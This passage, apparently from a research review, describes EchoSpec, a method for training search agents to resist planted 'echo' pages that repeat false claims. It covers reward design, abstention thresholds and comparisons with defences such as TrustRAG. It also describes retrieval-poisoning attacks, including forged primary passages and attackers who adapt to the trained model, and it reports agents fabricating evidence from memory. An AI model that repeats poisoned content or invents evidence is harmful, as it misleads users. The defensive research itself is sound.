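TrustSwap gives the model its evidence in advance, so it can't show whether training improves the search itself. Yang and colleagues trained search agents in the Wikipedia collection described earlier, where echoes of a false claim appear alongside a primary passage that states the true answer. They first tested five base models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and seven published agents that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. Adding eight echoes overturned between 58% and 73% of the answers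 that had been correct without them, and larger models did no better.

The questions took several steps to answer and were hard for these models even without echoes. Qwen2.5 7B answered only about 18% of the 1,114 questions correctly, so its deference rate is based on roughly 200 questions.

Repeating the true answer in the search results, with otherwise identical text, raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%. It also made one agent, Search-R1, stop searching just as early as repeating a false answer did. The agents were following whichever answer the search results repeated.

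Yang and colleagues argue that the usual training reward encourages guessing because it gives 1 point for a final answer that matches the correct one and 0 for anything else, including abstaining. When they trained Qwen2.5 7B with this reward, its abstention rate on questions whose evidence they had deleted fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps. The lost abstentions had been of limited value, though, because the models they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available.

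The reward's effect on deference is less clear. With eight echoes, deference rose from 58.8% to 67.7% in Qwen2.5 7B but fell from 70.0% to 66.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) blame rewards based only on the final answer for a related failure, in which agents ignore what they retrieved and make up evidence from memory.

Yang and colleagues propose an alternative, EchoSpec, which trains the agent on five kinds of change to the collection, each with a known correct response.

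| Change to the collection | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the primary passage | The original answer |
| Add echoes of a false claim | The original answer |
| Add echoes of the true claim | The original answer |
| Edit the primary passage to state a different answer | The new answer |
| Remove the primary passage | Abstain |

The true and false echoes differ only in the answer they give, so the agent can't learn to tell them apart by style or number and has to look for the primary passage.

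Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the agent already shows now and then, and the untrained models rarely searched past the echoes. The researchers therefore first trained the agent to imitate successful searches by a larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, which had been given the names of the articles that led to the answer. They kept 3,582 of these searches and removed the hints before training the smaller model on them. The second stage used reinforcement learning.

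One test question asks when the client of the architect William Flannery entered the publishing business. The echoes gave the wrong year, 1890, and Search-R1 stopped after one search and repeated it. The EchoSpec agent found Flannery's own article, which names his client as William Randolph Hearst, then searched for Hearst and found the correct year, 1887.

### The answering threshold

EchoSpec's reward makes a wrong answer worse than no answer. The agent receives:

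- 1 for a correct answer when it has retrieved the primary passage, or for abstaining when the passage is gone;
- 0.25 for a correct answer without the primary passage;
- 0 for abstaining on a question that has an answer;
- −λ for anything else, with λ set to 0.1.

Suppose the agent has retrieved the primary passage and its answer has probability *p* of being correct. Answering has an expected reward of

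*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−λ) = *p*(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better if

*p* > λ/(1 + λ)

At λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, which is very lenient. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.45, and one with a 5% chance has an expected reward of −0.045. A user who wanted the agent to answer only when it was 95% sure would need λ = 19. With the exact-match reward, λ and the threshold are both 0.

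If the agent has not retrieved the passage, a correct answer earns only 0.25, and the threshold becomes 0.1/0.35, or about 29%. This still assumes that the passage exists. In training, it was missing in about one attempt in eight, and abstaining then earned 1. If *q* is the probability that the passage is gone, abstaining has an expected reward of *q*, and answering without having found the passage is better only if

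*p* > (0.1 + *q*)/0.35

The threshold is 64% at *q* = 1/8 and 100% at *q* = 1/4. Under this reward, an agent that has failed to find the evidence should therefore be far more cautious than the paper's figure of 29% implies.

The trained agent is much less cautious than this. The tests used eight echoes and questions that the Qwen agent had answered correctly without them. When the agent missed the passage, it abstained only 31% of the time if one model had written the echoes, and 15% if another had. Yang and colleagues note that the formula describes the best response to the reward, which training may not produce.

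Standard GRPO would also have cancelled the effect of λ, because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. Suppose six attempts at a question all fail, two by abstaining and four by answering wrongly. After the division, each abstention scores +1.41 and each wrong answer −0.71, whether λ is 0.1 or 10. Agents trained with this division at λ = 0.1 soon abstained on 61% to 79% of the questions they could have answered. EchoSpec subtracts the group's average but skips the division.

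### Deference and accuracy under eight echoes

The table compares EchoSpec with other defences for Qwen2.5 7B. In MADAM-RAG, copies of a model debate the retrieved documents. "Deference" means the conditional deference defined earlier, and the last two columns cover all the questions.

| Method | Deference, one echo | Deference, eight echoes | Primary passage retrieved, eight echoes | Accuracy, eight echoes |
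|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Defensive prompt | 42.1% | 61.0% | 7.9% | 4.7% |
| Provenance gate | 44.9% | 59.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| TrustRAG | 35.4% | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| MADAM-RAG | 7.4% | 48.4% | 7.0% | 2.8% |
| Exact-match training | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% |
| EchoSpec | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| EchoSpec with TrustRAG | 13.8% | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% |

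EchoSpec halves deference under eight echoes, but the agent still answers only one question in six correctly. This is partly because the questions are hard, since it scores just 27.3% even with no echoes. It keeps about three-fifths of that accuracy under eight echoes, while Search-R1 drops from 26.3% to 6.8%.

TrustRAG, which needs no training, filters out clusters of similar pages. It achieves lower deference than EchoSpec but answers barely half as many questions correctly, because removing the echoes does not restore the passage they displaced. In the Hearst example, the model abstained after TrustRAG removed the echoes. TrustRAG is also much weaker against a single echo, and it removes echoes of true answers along with false ones. In one of the two test sets, eight echoes of the true answer raised the model's accuracy to 51.7% without a defense, but only to 25.1% with TrustRAG.

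TrustRAG and EchoSpec work well together because they address different problems, and combining them gives the lowest deference under eight echoes. Their ranking also depends on the search engine. When Yang and colleagues switched to a simple keyword retriever, TrustRAG's deference rose to 33.4% and EchoSpec's fell to 25.1%.

Most of EchoSpec's resistance to echoes comes from the imitation stage. Deference under eight echoes was 69.4% without that stage and 47.2% with that stage alone. Using examples from the larger model was also important, since deference was 51.5% when the 7B model produced its own.

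The penalty for wrong answers, by contrast, hardly affected deference. Without the penalty (λ = 0), deference was 29.3% and accuracy was slightly higher, at 19.5%. But abstention on questions with deleted evidence fell from 37.6% to 20.6%, so the penalty mainly makes the agent more likely to abstain when it lacks evidence.

Even with the penalty, the agent abstained on only 37.6% of questions whose evidence was gone, and it also abstained on 27.8% of those whose evidence was intact. The Llama version distinguished the two cases better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0%. On seven standard question sets without planted echoes, the Qwen agent answered 34.9% of all questions correctly, compared with 38.4% for Search-R1, which never abstained on them. But the Qwen agent was right on 47.1% of the questions it did answer.

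### Finding the evidence and believing it

Yang and colleagues conclude that search agents weigh evidence well once they have it, and that the main problem is finding it. When the agents without EchoSpec training retrieved the primary passage, they deferred to eight echoes in 25% to 34% of cases, no more often than they deferred to one. *DRNoise* seems to contradict this conclusion, because its agents often gave the false answer even after retrieving every record they needed.

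The passage in the Wikipedia test states the answer, while the agents in *DRNoise* had to derive it from several records. When the *DRNoise* collection included a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4's deference was only slightly above the Wikipedia figures. The Wikipedia result therefore applies to questions that a single passage can answer.

"Well" is also too strong a word for agents that give the false answer in a quarter to a third of these cases. The comparison may also overstate their performance, since the questions on which an agent finds the passage could be the easier ones.

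Another experiment in the same paper suggests that finding the primary passage is not enough. When the researchers made Search-R1 run at least three searches before answering, it retrieved the passage for 29.5% of the questions, more often than EchoSpec did, but still deferred in 55.5% of cases. Yang and colleagues explain that agents without their training use extra searches to confirm the false answer.

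Search-R1 had done this unprompted when asked who wrote a song performed by the singer Brandi Carlile. The echoes named Tim Hanseroth, so it searched for him, learned that he was a songwriter who worked with Carlile, and gave his name as the answer, but the actual writer was Phil Hanseroth. EchoSpec's agent looked up the song instead. EchoSpec's training also seems to have improved how the agent uses evidence. When the agent retrieved the primary passage, it deferred to eight echoes in only 5.6% of cases on one test set and 13.0% on the other.

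### Forged originals

EchoSpec trains the agent to accept the content of the primary passage, even after someone has edited it. This is right when the edit is an honest correction, such as an encyclopedia fixing a date that older pages still get wrong. But the agent can't tell a forged correction from an honest one, so the training that protects it against echoes also makes it more likely to repeat a forgery. In tests with edited passages, the trained Qwen agent gave the substituted answer to 13.5% of questions on one test set and 16.9% on the other, up from 7.9% and 10.2% before training.

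The agent cannot check for forgery because the search returns passages without information about their sources. It learns to follow the steps of a question until it finds a passage that supports an answer, which is useful for research but does not involve judging whether sources are credible.

An attacker who knew this could plant a false biography of Hearst instead of bare claims about Flannery's client. With a language model, writing a biography takes little more effort than writing eight echoes. The main obstacle would be getting it onto a site that search engines treat as authoritative, and the site and the search engine provide that protection, not the training.

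### Attackers who respond to the training

In all three training experiments, the researchers chose the manipulation before testing the trained model, so no attacker adapted to that model. Schuster and colleagues repeated tables word for word. Su and colleagues tried two label changes that were absent from training, which helps show whether the model had merely memorised the swap, but they did not look for the changes most likely to fool it.

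Yang and colleagues come closest to showing what a different attacker might achieve. A Qwen3 model wrote the echoes for training and for one test set, and Microsoft's Phi-4 wrote those for the other test set. With eight echoes, the trained Qwen agent deferred in 19.0% of cases when Qwen3 wrote them and 38.8% when Phi-4 did. The two test sets used different questions, but the untrained model deferred at similar rates on both (57.1% and 60.5%), so the questions probably explain little of the gap.

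Almost all of the gap came from cases in which the agent missed the primary passage and had only the echoes to rely on. In those cases, it was less likely to distrust unfamiliar wording. Phi-4's echoes doubled the deference rate even though they were not written to deceive this agent. On these echoes, the deference rate was 25.0% with TrustRAG alone, lower than with EchoSpec alone.

A real attacker could revise the echoes until the agent accepted them, as CORE does with product descriptions. Practicing would be easy, because EchoSpec's code is public and a full training run takes about two hours on four graphics processors.

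Developers could prepare for this by training the search agent against such an attacker. One model would earn a reward whenever its planted pages made the agent give the false answer. The agent would then train on those pages, and the two models would continue training in turns. EchoSpec's collection would suit this training because the correct response to every change is known. Developers would also have to include honest pages that resemble the attacks, or the agent might learn to distrust small publishers as well as fake pages.

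This kind of training would still fail against a forgery worded exactly like an honest correction. To tell the two apart, the agent would need information from outside the text, such as the address that served the page or an independent record of its earlier versions.
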